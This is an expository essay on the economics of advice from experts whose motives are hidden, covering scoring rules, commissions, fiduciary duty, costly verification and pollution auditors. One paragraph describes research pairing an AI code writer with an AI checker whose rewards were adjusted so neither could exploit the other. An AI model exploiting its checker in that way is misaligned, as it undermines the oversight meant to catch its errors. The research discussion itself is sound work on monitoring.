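Other evidence suggests that reputation matters more for some firms than for others. Rasch and Waibel used undercover tests by the German Automobile Association and found that garages had more incentive to overcharge if they had little concern for their reputation or serious financial problems, and that more intense competition reduced this incentive. But Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, found significantly more fraud under price competition than under fixed prices in a laboratory market where experts could build reputations. Lower prices leave an expert with less to lose when a customer goes elsewhere.

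### Misconduct records

American investors can look beyond their own experience, because a public website, BrokerCheck, lists customer disputes and disciplinary actions against individual financial advisers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used it to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only 6 of the 23 kinds of entry as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. By this measure, 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record. The median settlement was $40,000.

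About a third of these advisers were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm in the same place and time. A bad record is therefore a useful warning, though it doesn't prove that the adviser has always had bad motives. Levine (2021) describes an equilibrium in which a person with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps it. An adviser whom careful clients already avoid has less trust to lose by cheating other clients.

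*The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru 2019) reports that about half of the financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs within a year. Of those, 44 percent found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 75 percent of all offenders were still working as advisers the following year. Those who changed firms tended to move to ones that employed more advisers with misconduct records and punished misconduct less. At Oppenheimer & Co., almost one adviser in five had such a record, compared with fewer than one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

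Matvos and Seru think such firms survive because some clients don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors than at firms with wealthier or professional clients, who probably check more carefully. The misconduct rate was 19 percent higher in counties where both incomes and education were below the national average. This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because those counties may differ in other ways.

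If the 7 percent of advisers with misconduct records offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 35 percent of new misconduct, and advisers with clean records commit the rest. A client who avoids everyone with a record therefore lowers the risk of misconduct by only about 30 percent. That figure covers only misconduct serious enough to enter the record. An adviser who steers clients into expensive but legal funds for the commission can do so for a whole career without an entry on BrokerCheck.

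## Can payment make an expert honest when the motive is unknown?

A client who can't discover an adviser's motive can try to outweigh it with money. If accurate advice earns the adviser more than biased advice, a hidden commission no longer matters. But it is hard for the client to know how much to pay and what to pay for.

### Paying for accuracy

Forecasts are the easiest kind of advice to reward, because the client can compare them with what happens. Suppose an adviser believes that a fund has a probability p of beating a savings account next year, and tells the client that the probability is r. At the end of the year, the client pays the adviser

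k × [1 − (x − r)²],

where x is 1 if the fund beat the account and 0 if it didn't. With k = 100, an adviser who said 60 percent earns 84 dollars if the fund wins and 64 dollars if it loses. The squared error is called the quadratic or Brier score, after Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The adviser's average pay is

k × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the outcome is, and the adviser's report doesn't affect it. The last term is zero only when r equals p, so the adviser earns the most on average by reporting p. A payment rule is called a proper scoring rule if forecasters earn the most on average by reporting their true beliefs.

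This holds only if the adviser has nothing else at stake. Suppose the client will put a share r of their savings into the fund, and the fund company secretly pays the adviser s dollars if the client invests everything and proportionately less otherwise. The adviser now also earns s × r, and the best report becomes

r = p + s/(2k).

The table shows the adviser's average income when p is 60 percent, k is 100 and s is 20.

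| Forecast | Pay for accuracy | With the hidden commission |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $85 |
| 60% (honest) | $76 | $88 |
| 70% | $75 | $89 |
| 80% | $72 | $88 |

The adviser exaggerates by 10 points because a small exaggeration barely reduces the accuracy pay. Raising k to 1,000 would reduce the exaggeration to one point, but it would also raise the adviser's average accuracy pay from 76 to 760 dollars, to counter a commission of at most 20 dollars. The client could deduct a fixed fee of 700 dollars without affecting the incentive, but an adviser who said 60 percent would then owe the client 60 dollars whenever the fund lost, and many advisers would refuse such a contract.

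A client who knows s doesn't need the larger payment, because they can subtract 10 points from every forecast. The adviser has no reason to respond by adding 20, since the accuracy pay depends on the original forecast. With cheap talk, the same subtraction would only lead to more exaggeration. A client who doesn't know s can't correct the forecast this way, but raising k still helps, provided the client can put an upper limit on s. If the hidden commission could be as large as 2,000 dollars, keeping the error to one point would require a k of 100,000.

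Payment for accuracy also has to cover the cost of research. With k at 100, an adviser who knows nothing can say 50 percent and earn 75 dollars, so even perfect information adds only 25 dollars. All proper scoring rules reward honest reporting, but some reward research better than others. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) examines which ones best encourage experts to gather information.

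### Deducting the expert's stake

Many decisions are all or nothing, which makes exaggeration more tempting. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast reaches 50 percent, the kickback is 20 dollars and k is again 100. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 30 percent loses only 4 dollars in accuracy pay by saying 50 percent, and gains the 20-dollar kickback. The forecaster will say 50 percent whenever the true belief is between about 5 and 50 percent. Raising k to 1,000 narrows this range, but only to between 36 and 50 percent.

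Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule that pays for accuracy and subtracts whatever the expert gains from the decision. If the mayor rents the hall, the forecaster's pay falls by 20 dollars, which cancels the kickback and makes an honest forecast the forecaster's best strategy again. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance and only has to be able to check afterwards which venue the mayor chose.

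The mayor needs to know the size of the kickback. Suppose it could be anything from 0 to 20 dollars, and the mayor deducts 10 as a compromise. A forecaster who gets 20 still gains 10 dollars if the mayor rents the hall, and will exaggerate the risk whenever their true belief is between 18 and 50 percent. A forecaster who gets no kickback was unbiased before the deduction, but now loses 10 dollars if the mayor rents the hall, and so has a reason to understate the risk when their true belief is between 50 and 82 percent.

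Boutilier proves that this damage is limited. If the decision maker knows each of the expert's stakes to within δ dollars, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or at most δ if the decision maker places every estimate at the same point in its range, such as the midpoint. The remaining lies also tend to occur near the threshold, where the decision maker loses little by choosing wrongly. For example, a forecaster might get the mayor to rent the hall at a 45 percent chance of rain, but the mayor would lose little because 45 percent is close to the 50 percent at which the mayor is indifferent. Boutilier therefore suggests making the penalties for inaccuracy steepest around the thresholds that matter most.

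These guarantees are least useful when the motive is completely hidden. A mayor who has never heard of the kickback has no value for δ, and the forecaster, if asked, has a reason to understate it. The forecaster may also refuse to take part, hoping that the mayor will rent the hall without a forecast. To rule this out, the mayor may have to offer as much as the forecaster could ever gain from one venue over the other. Boutilier recommends using experts whose interests match the decision maker's or whose stakes are small, or employees whom a manager can require to make forecasts. But the first two options require knowing the expert's motive.

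### The option nobody tries

The mayor will find out whether it rained, whichever venue the town used. But a patient who has an operation never finds out whether the drug would have worked, so nobody can score the doctor's forecast about the drug. This is a problem even if the doctor has no stake in the choice.

Suppose the doctor believes the operation has a 50 percent chance of curing the patient and the drug 10 percent. The patient will choose whichever treatment the doctor rates higher, and will pay for accuracy with k at 100. If the doctor is honest, the patient has the operation and the doctor earns 75 dollars on average. If the doctor says the operation has only a 5 percent chance, the patient takes the drug and the doctor earns 91 dollars on average, because the drug's failure is easier to predict.

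Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) gives an expert the right incentives when the decision maker picks the option most likely to succeed. They constructed an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert, but found that in a market where several experts trade on their forecasts, a trader can always gain by exaggerating.

Chen and colleagues showed that the decision maker can get honest forecasts about every option by choosing partly at random, which requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, as *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) notes. The patient might follow the doctor's advice 99 times in 100 and otherwise take the lower-rated treatment. The doctor's score on that treatment would be multiplied by about 100 because it rarely counts. Both forecasts then carry the same weight on average, so the doctor can't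 gain by influencing the choice. But one patient in 100 gets the treatment the doctor thinks is worse. A hospital running a trial might accept that, but a patient with one illness probably wouldn't. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) finds that when experts compete, the random choice can be limited to options the decision maker would be willing to try.

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead give the expert a share in the result. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) lists their work among the partial solutions for a single expert. An expert who receives 1 percent of the client's profit wants the client to choose the most profitable option, so the expert recommends it. Offering shares at a range of prices also reveals how much profit the expert expects. The method can't strictly reward honesty about other details, such as how risky the option is, without distorting the recommendation. As with any bonus,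 the client also has to guess the size of a hidden commission to know how large a share would outweigh it.

### Why firms pay commissions

The company that sells the product often pays the adviser, and rewards sales rather than accuracy. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Misselling through Agents*, explain why a firm might do this even though it leads to bad advice. Their agents must both find customers and advise them on whether the product is suitable, and rewarding agents for finding customers undermines their advice.

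Suppose finding each potential customer takes 300 dollars' worth of an agent's time, and the product suits 60 out of 100 customers. If the agent honestly turns the other 40 away, the firm must pay 500 dollars per sale to cover the agent's time. But the agent can then earn another 500 dollars by telling one of those 40 that the product is a good fit. A firm that tolerates this can lower the commission to 300 dollars and get 100 sales for what it would otherwise pay for 60. Whether it does so depends on the fines, compensation and lost business it expects from misselling.

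Commissions can also be useful when several firms compete for the same adviser. In Inderst and Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2011), commissions make advisers respond to suppliers' incentives, which may reflect suppliers' costs. Suppose two insurers each sell a policy for 100 dollars, but one can provide it for 40 and the other for 70. The lower-cost insurer can afford the larger commission, so an adviser will tend to recommend its policy to clients who would do about equally well with either. Each such recommendation saves 30 dollars of resources. An adviser who earned the same on both policies would have no reason to consider the difference in cost. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore find situations in which mandatory disclosure or a cap on commissions has unintended consequences, and Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* reports that bans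 can also reduce cost-efficiency.

This defence of commissions works only where a high commission reflects a low cost and the recommended product is still suitable. It doesn't fit the Indian life insurance agents, who earned high commissions on policies that were worse for any customer. The saving may also go to the insurer instead of the client.

### What happened when commissions were banned

At the end of 2012, Britain's Retail Distribution Review ended the commissions that providers paid to investment advisers. The reform also required higher qualifications and clearer information about charges, according to the *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator. The regulator's chief executive, Martin Wheatley, reported a "very noticeable decline" in sales of products that had previously paid higher commissions,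 according to ifa's *UK advice laws diminish product bias* (2014). Better training might explain part of that fall, but the link with past commissions suggests that money had been influencing the advice.

According to Professional Adviser, the consultancy Europe Economics found that product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, while advisers charged their clients more. Clients could now see what they were paying for advice, but it isn't clear from these two changes whether they paid less in total.

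The Netherlands banned commissions on complex products such as mortgages and life insurance in 2013. Risseeuw, Hoefsloot and colleagues evaluated the effects for the finance ministry in *Zakelijker verhoudingen* (2017). They found that providers had stopped offering products designed around a commission, and that advisers no longer had a financial reason to push a particular product or persuade clients to replace one policy with another. Advice also complied better with legal standards, but people in the industry attributed this mainly to supervision, stricter qualifications and better software. Not all of them believed clients were getting more suitable products.

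Risseeuw and colleagues relied largely on interviews and a survey of advisers, who may have an interest in saying their advice has improved. They couldn't tell from the available data whether providers had taken the whole commission out of their prices, although providers and advisers said they usually had. The evidence of savings is firmer for investors who chose their own investments and had been paying commissions for advice they didn't receive. The Dutch market regulator, the AFM, found that after the ban these investors typically paid about 0.25 percent of their investments per year, at least 0.5 percentage points less than before. It estimated the total saving at 300 million euros a year, based on data from the five largest banks.

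Banning commissions doesn't fully align advisers' interests with their clients'. More than half of the Dutch advisers said they never or only sometimes charged clients whom they had advised to buy nothing, so like Chung and Harbaugh's neutral experts, they still need a sale. Dutch advisers also became reluctant to raise problems clients hadn't asked about, because they doubted clients would pay for the extra advice. Commissions used to give them a reason to mention insurance a client lacked, whether or not the client needed it.

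### Is biased advice better than none?

The main argument against bans is that some clients will go without advice once they see its price. In Britain, the number of advisers rose from 35,000 in 2012 to 36,400 in 2019, according to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market*, so there was no lasting collapse in supply. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. But this comparison starts more than four years after the ban, so it doesn't show how many people lost their advisers at first.

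Advice remained mostly a service for wealthier people. The average client had over £150,000 under advice, while 54 percent of adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal help with their decisions in the previous year. Most people who hadn't sought full advice said they didn't need it. The FCA also blamed weak competition, which gave firms little reason to develop cheaper services. These figures don't measure how many of the same people would have received advice under the old system.

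The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Wet- en regelgeving financiële markten* (2018), a letter to parliament, offers more direct evidence. It describes an experiment in which researchers gave consumers a clear overview of services and their prices. Consumers moved toward the cheaper services, and those who couldn't answer any of four questions about finance were the most likely to do without an adviser. People with low incomes were no more likely than others to do so. In the actual market, where consumers rarely compared prices, only 2 percent of recent buyers cited cost as a reason for going without advice. The ministry concluded that the ban had not caused a problem with access to advice, but the experiment suggests that one could develop if prices became easier to compare.

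How much a client loses by going without biased advice depends on what they would do instead. In an FCA illustration, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. Suppose a biased adviser had persuaded the client to invest, but in a fund whose extra fees took two percentage points off the return each year. The client would have had about £18,200, £3,700 less than with good advice but £6,500 more than with none.

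If a ban saves those two points for everyone who keeps an adviser, even after fees, it benefits clients on average as long as fewer than about 37 percent of them give up on advice and leave their money in cash. The 2008 starting point makes investing look unusually good, so over many other periods a ban would still benefit clients on average even if more of them gave up on advice. The argument for biased advice is also much weaker for clients who would otherwise have bought a cheap index fund, like those whom the Boston advisers steered toward expensive funds.

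### A duty to act in the client's interest

Regulators can also leave commissions in place and penalize advisers for bad advice. A fiduciary duty legally requires advisers to act in their clients' interest. If the advice was clearly unsuitable, a client who sues for a breach may not need to discover a secret commission, so the duty can deter bad advice even when nobody knows the adviser's motives.

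In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) study how this duty affects American sales of annuities, contracts that can turn savings into a retirement income. They distinguish two ways the duty can change the market. It can raise a firm's fixed costs, for example through extra paperwork, which may drive out good advisers along with bad ones. It can also raise the cost of giving low-quality advice specifically, which gives the remaining firms a reason to advise better.

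Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, each further tightening of the duty improved the quality of advice. If the duty only added paperwork, tightening it might reduce the supply of advice without giving any adviser a better incentive. Deterrence still depends on somebody noticing the bad advice, which is hard when the buyer may not learn for decades whether the product was a good choice.

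## How much checking does it take to keep an expert honest?

How often a client must check to deter bad advice depends on what the adviser gains by giving it and loses if caught. Suppose an adviser gains g dollars from a false report that goes unnoticed, and pays a penalty of F dollars if the client checks the report and finds it false. If the client checks with probability p, a lie earns the adviser on average

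(1 − p) × g − p × F.

Lying doesn't pay if the chance of a check, p, is at least g/(g + F), where g is the gain from an undetected lie and F is the penalty for a detected one. With a gain of 100 dollars and a penalty of 400, the client needs to check one report in five, as long as the adviser can't predict which one. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1968 paper by Becker, who modeled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment.

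A client who doesn't know the adviser's motive doesn't know g. If the hidden gain might be 1,600 dollars instead of 100, the client has to check 80 percent of reports to be sure of deterring lies. The table gives the checking rate needed for several gains and penalties.

| Adviser's gain from a lie | Penalty of $400 | Penalty of $1,600 | Penalty of $6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
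| $400 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| $1,600 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| $6,400 | 94% | 80% | 50% |

A larger penalty for lying lets the client check fewer reports, but few advisers could pay an unlimited penalty, and one mistaken check would ruin an honest adviser. Checks can also miss lies. If a check exposes only half of them, the client has to check 40 percent of reports instead of 20. Where the table gives 80 percent, even checking every report wouldn't be enough.

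A client may do better to tolerate some lies than to deter every adviser from lying. Suppose 100 advisers each make one report, a check costs 20 dollars, and each undetected lie costs the client 200. Most of the advisers would gain 100 dollars from a lie, but a few would gain 1,600, and the client can't tell which. If the penalty for a detected lie is 400 dollars, 20 checks deter only the advisers with the small gain. Deterring everyone takes 80 checks, which cost 1,200 dollars more. With 20 checks, each adviser who still lies costs the client 160 dollars on average, so the extra checks are worth their cost only if at least 8 of the 100 advisers have the large gain.

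### A checker who checks only when it pays

The formula assumes the client keeps checking after advisers stop lying. But if every report is honest, each check wastes 20 dollars, so the client is tempted to stop, and advisers who notice this will start to lie.

A check costs 20 dollars and finding a lie saves 200, so checking is worth the cost only if at least 10 percent of reports are false. Suppose every adviser gains 100 dollars from an undetected lie and faces a penalty of 400 for a detected one. By Agarwal and colleagues' formulas, in the only equilibrium 10 percent of reports are false and the client checks 20 percent of all reports. For every 100 reports, the client spends 400 dollars on checks and loses 1,600 to the eight lies that go unchecked. A client who could commit to checking 20 percent of reports, whatever happened, would spend the same 400 dollars and lose nothing to lies.

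Without that commitment, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce lying. If the penalty rose to 1,600 dollars, the client would check only 6 percent of reports, and 10 percent of all reports would still be false. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, heavier penalties weaken the incentive to check. Cheaper checks and rewards for the checker do reduce lying. An inspector who earned 2,000 dollars for each lie found would keep checking until only 1 percent of reports were false, but would also gain from accusing honest advisers.

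Agarwal and colleagues applied the idea to a pair of AI models, one that wrote code and one that checked it. The researchers kept adjusting both models' rewards during training so that neither could settle into exploiting the other. This reduced confident wrong answers on programming tests by up to 52 percent.

A regulator can commit to checking more easily than a single client can, because it can announce how often it will check and pick reports at random. A single client also pays the full cost of a check, while the adviser's other clients share the benefit of deterrence. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar problem among people who use AI. Relying on AI without checking may suit each of them, but Hila argues that it lowers the standards of knowledge they all depend on.

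### Which reports should the client check?

In 1979 Robert Townsend studied a lender who can learn a borrower's income only by paying for a check. Suppose the borrower owes 60 dollars whatever they earn, and the lender checks only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A borrower who earned 100 gains nothing by claiming to have earned 80, because the payment is still 60. Claiming 40 would reduce the payment but lead to a check. The lender can therefore accept most reports without checking.

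The lender saves money by knowing which lies the borrower would want to tell. Similarly, a client who knows that an adviser earns more on fund A than on fund B needs to check the advice only when the adviser recommends A. If the adviser might be biased toward either fund, the client has to check the advice whichever fund the adviser recommends.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, credit Townsend with starting this line of research and extend it to several people who compete for the same thing. In one example, a government must decide which town gets a new hospital. Every town wants it, and each town alone knows how much use the hospital would get there. The government can't fine a town for lying, but it can refuse to build there.

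Suppose there are two towns, X and Y. The hospital's value in each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. If the government always checks the higher claim and builds there only if the claim is true, neither town gains by lying. The hospital is then worth 67 on average, or 59 after the cost of the check.

The government can do slightly better by making X the favourite. If Y claims less than 40, X gets the hospital without a check. If Y claims more, the government checks the higher claim and builds there if it is true. Y still can't win with a false claim, because it never wins without a check. X has no reason to lie either, since its claim matters only when Y claims more than 40, and then X also needs to pass a check to win. The government now checks only 60 percent of the time, and the average value after costs rises to 61, compared with 50 without any checks.

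The cut-off is 40 because, when Y is worth exactly that, the government does equally well on average whether it checks or picks X without checking. The better of the two towns is then worth 58 on average, or 50 after the cost of the check, which equals X's average value. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other kind of rule does better. They also find that the favourite is more likely to be a town that is expensive to check or whose value is less uncertain.

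The government has to know that every town wants the hospital, but not how badly. A mayor who lies can never win it, so one who would gain a lot from it has no more reason to lie than one who would gain a little. Ben-Porath and colleagues also assume that a check always reveals the truth.

Sometimes the decision maker can check a claim only after handing over the prize. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study this case with limited penalties for false claims. With many candidates, the best rule is to shortlist everyone who claims more than a certain value, add some of those who claim less, and draw the winner at random from the shortlist. A candidate then gains less by exaggerating than if the highest claim always won.

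### When the client notices only some lies

A client may sense that a claim is false without learning the truth. Ivan Balbuzanov added this kind of imperfect lie detection to Crawford and Sobel's game and showed that it can make full honesty possible.

A client must decide what share of their savings to put into stocks, and their adviser is known to want 10 percentage points more than is best for the client. Without lie detection, the adviser can credibly say only "low" or "high". Now suppose the client has a 5 percent chance of noticing that a figure is false. The client follows the adviser's figure unless they notice a lie. If they notice one, they invest everything in stocks when the figure was below 50 percent, and nothing when it was 50 percent or more.

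An honest adviser misses their own target by 10 points, for a squared loss of 100. An adviser who exaggerates by 10 points usually hits the target but has a 5 percent chance of missing it by at least 50 points, for an average squared loss of at least 125, so the adviser does better to report the exact figure. With a bias of 20 points, the client would need a 20 percent chance of noticing a lie, so a client who doesn't know the size of the bias needs better detection to be safe.

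This can also fail if the client is too good at detecting lies. If the client noticed every lie, an adviser who wanted them to invest everything could say "10 percent" and count on them to see that it was false. The equilibrium also depends on a reaction that few clients would have, which is to conclude from a false "60 percent" that the right figure is zero. Most would more naturally suspect that it is 50.

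Even an adviser who always wants the same thing can be informative if some lies are detected. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas studied such advisers, an example being stock analysts who always want the highest price. Suppose investors notice half of all lies, and a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, analysts whose companies are worth less than 0.4 lie and claim a value above 0.6, and the others tell the truth.

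Investors fully believe claims between 0.4 and 0.6, because a liar would claim more. They pay only 0.6 when the claim is higher, since some of those claims are lies. When they notice a lie, they pay 0.2, the average value of the liars' companies. A liar therefore gets 0.4 on average, so analysts whose companies are worth more than that prefer to tell the truth. The reports reduce investors' average squared error by 30 percent, but wouldn't reduce it at all if investors couldn't detect lies.

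### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor gains by reporting what the factory wants. The regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' licences, but it rarely checked their work. By the deterrence formula, even a severe penalty has little effect if checks are very unlikely.

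*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a reform with 473 factories over two years. Half of the factories, chosen at random, entered a new system in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

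| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Chance |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | Very little oversight | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the usual system, the fee was often too low to cover the cost of measuring, so some auditors probably didn't measure at all. Auditors reported that 73 percent of factories had particle levels in their smoke just below the legal limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, only 19 percent were in that range and 59 percent were over the limit.

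The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations in the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less. Their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other factories', mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It usually threatened to close factories or cut off their power if they exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but seldom did so if they were just over it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it depends partly on a few very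 dirty factories in the comparison group. If the most extreme readings are given less weight, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

In terms of the formula, the reform raised the chance of a check and removed much of the gain from lying, since a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The higher fee also gave auditors more to lose. Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate a cost of 1,300 dollars per factory and a benefit of 7,300 dollars.

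The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the colleges that checked them. The regulator was also unusually committed. It approved the changes and had its own people on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. But the researchers never had to find out what any auditor privately wanted, because they knew that factories might reward leniency and they could measure the smoke again.

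### Can checking make experts less willing to help?

People may put in less effort if they feel distrusted. Kosfeld and Falk (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a game in which one player, the agent, received 120 units of money and could give some to another, the principal. The principal received two units for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a small minimum gift or set no minimum.

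When the principal required at least 5 units, agents gave 12 on average, compared with 25 when they were free to give nothing. Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those said they saw it as a sign of distrust. The harm disappeared when the minimum was 20, because the extra units that selfish agents were forced to give made up for the loss from the others.

In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the experiment three times with 364 students in Germany and Italy. The table shows the average gift in each version.

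| Experiment | Minimum of 5: controlled | Minimum of 5: free | Minimum of 10: controlled | Minimum of 10: free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and Falk | 12.2 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 13.8 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| Trento, mostly economics and business | 12.1 | 11.2 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| Jena, mostly economics and business | 15.5 | 20.5 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

Some agents in the repetitions also gave less when the principal controlled them, but this rarely outweighed the benefit of imposing a minimum. Ploner and colleagues conclude that the original result came from the particular participants. They also found that control did more harm than good when students received a flat fee and the gifts were hypothetical. People may resent control more when resentment costs them nothing, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask employees how they would react.

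These experiments tested the effect of requiring a minimum gift, not of checking whether a report is true, so they provide little direct evidence about monitoring experts. They are most relevant to work that the client can't check. A doctor who resents having every prescription reviewed might spend less time listening to patients, and the reviews wouldn't reveal it. In a further test by Kosfeld and Falk, the experimenters imposed the minimum on everyone, so that the principal had no choice, and agents no longer gave less. This suggests that experts may resent random checks less if the same rule applies to all of them.

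### Advice that a computer can check

An expert's motive hardly matters when a client can check the advice completely and easily. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Both he and the company had much to gain from solving such a famous problem, and the proof was 17 million lines long, far too much for anyone to read in a day. Yet the next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct.

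This was possible because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, so nobody checking it had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Dozens of people ran the check on their own machines. They used several checking programs written by different people, so a fault in one program was unlikely to let a mistake through. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent check at the University of Waterloo confirmed that all 175,187 files were valid and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

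Mathematicians have begun to wait for such checks before announcing results. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September that Tristan Buckmaster had released three results with Lean proofs but held back a fourth, about a variant of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids, because its check hadn't finished.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement is the right one. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Someone who wanted to cheat could write a statement that covers only zeros with a real part greater than 1. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the statement would be worthless because there are no such zeros.

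In this case, Alpöge couldn't have tailored the formal statement to suit the proof, because the statement was written first. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in number theory had examined the statement, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

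A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. Rubinstein has been using AI to help write an explanation for human readers. The second draft, from November 22, was 265 pages long and still took the main inequality from the Lean proof instead of proving it.

Few other kinds of advice can be put in this form. Which of two funds is better for a client depends on future returns and on how much risk the client can bear, and no computer can prove the answer. Software could check parts of the advice, for example by comparing the funds' fees or by showing that one of the Indian life insurance policies was worse than an alternative in every outcome. But an adviser can pass these checks without ever mentioning the better fund. The client may have to ask another expert to find out what the adviser left out.

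## When does a second expert help?

A second adviser can supply what the first left out, or contradict a false recommendation. In the earlier example of funds A and B, half of all advisers tell the truth and the other half always say "A". A client who hears "A" from one adviser should think there is a two-thirds chance that A is better. If two independently chosen advisers both say "A", the chance rises to four fifths, because they can both be wrong only if both are biased. If either says "B", B is certainly better. The second adviser raises the client's average payoff from 0.775 to 0.875, slightly more than the 0.850 the client would get by learning the first adviser's motive.

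That gain disappears if both advisers work for a firm that pays everyone to sell A. Either both are biased or neither is, so the client learns nothing new from the second "A".

### Competing evidence

Opposed interests help most when experts have evidence they can't fake. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the argument that the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, some expert wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the experts' preferences may not need this competition, since they already read silence as bad news. Competition matters more for a naive decision maker, but it is reliable only if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed.

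In the earlier example based on Onuchic's model, advisers who wanted the client to buy a fund showed only ratings above 50, and advisers who wanted the opposite showed only ratings below 50. A client who consults one of each sees every rating without needing to know which adviser is which.

But the client does need one adviser on each side. If each adviser is equally likely to be on either side, independently of the other, there is a one-in-four chance that both will want to hide the rating. If they are always on the same side, half of the ratings stay hidden, as with a single adviser.

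An adviser can also hide the truth by being vague. In *Manipulative Disclosure*, Mezzetti (2020) studied an expert who must report a range that contains the truth but can make the range as wide as they like. If clients know that the expert wants a higher figure, they assume the lowest figure in any range, so the expert may as well be exact. Clients can't do this if the expert might lean either way. Suppose one adviser knows that the client should invest 40 percent and another knows that the client should invest 60, but both want 50. Either can say "between 40 and 60", and a client who picks the middle will invest the 50 percent they wanted. A second adviser who wanted a figure further from 50 would gain by proving the exact number.

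### When the experts can only talk

Two advisers who both want the client to invest too much can still prevent each other from exaggerating if they report at the same time. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit Krishna and Morgan with a simple rule for this case, which is to follow the lower figure. If the right share is 50 percent and one adviser says 50, the other gains nothing by saying 60. The client needs to know that both advisers lean upward, but not by how much. An adviser who secretly wanted the client to invest only 40 percent would say 40, and the client would follow that figure.

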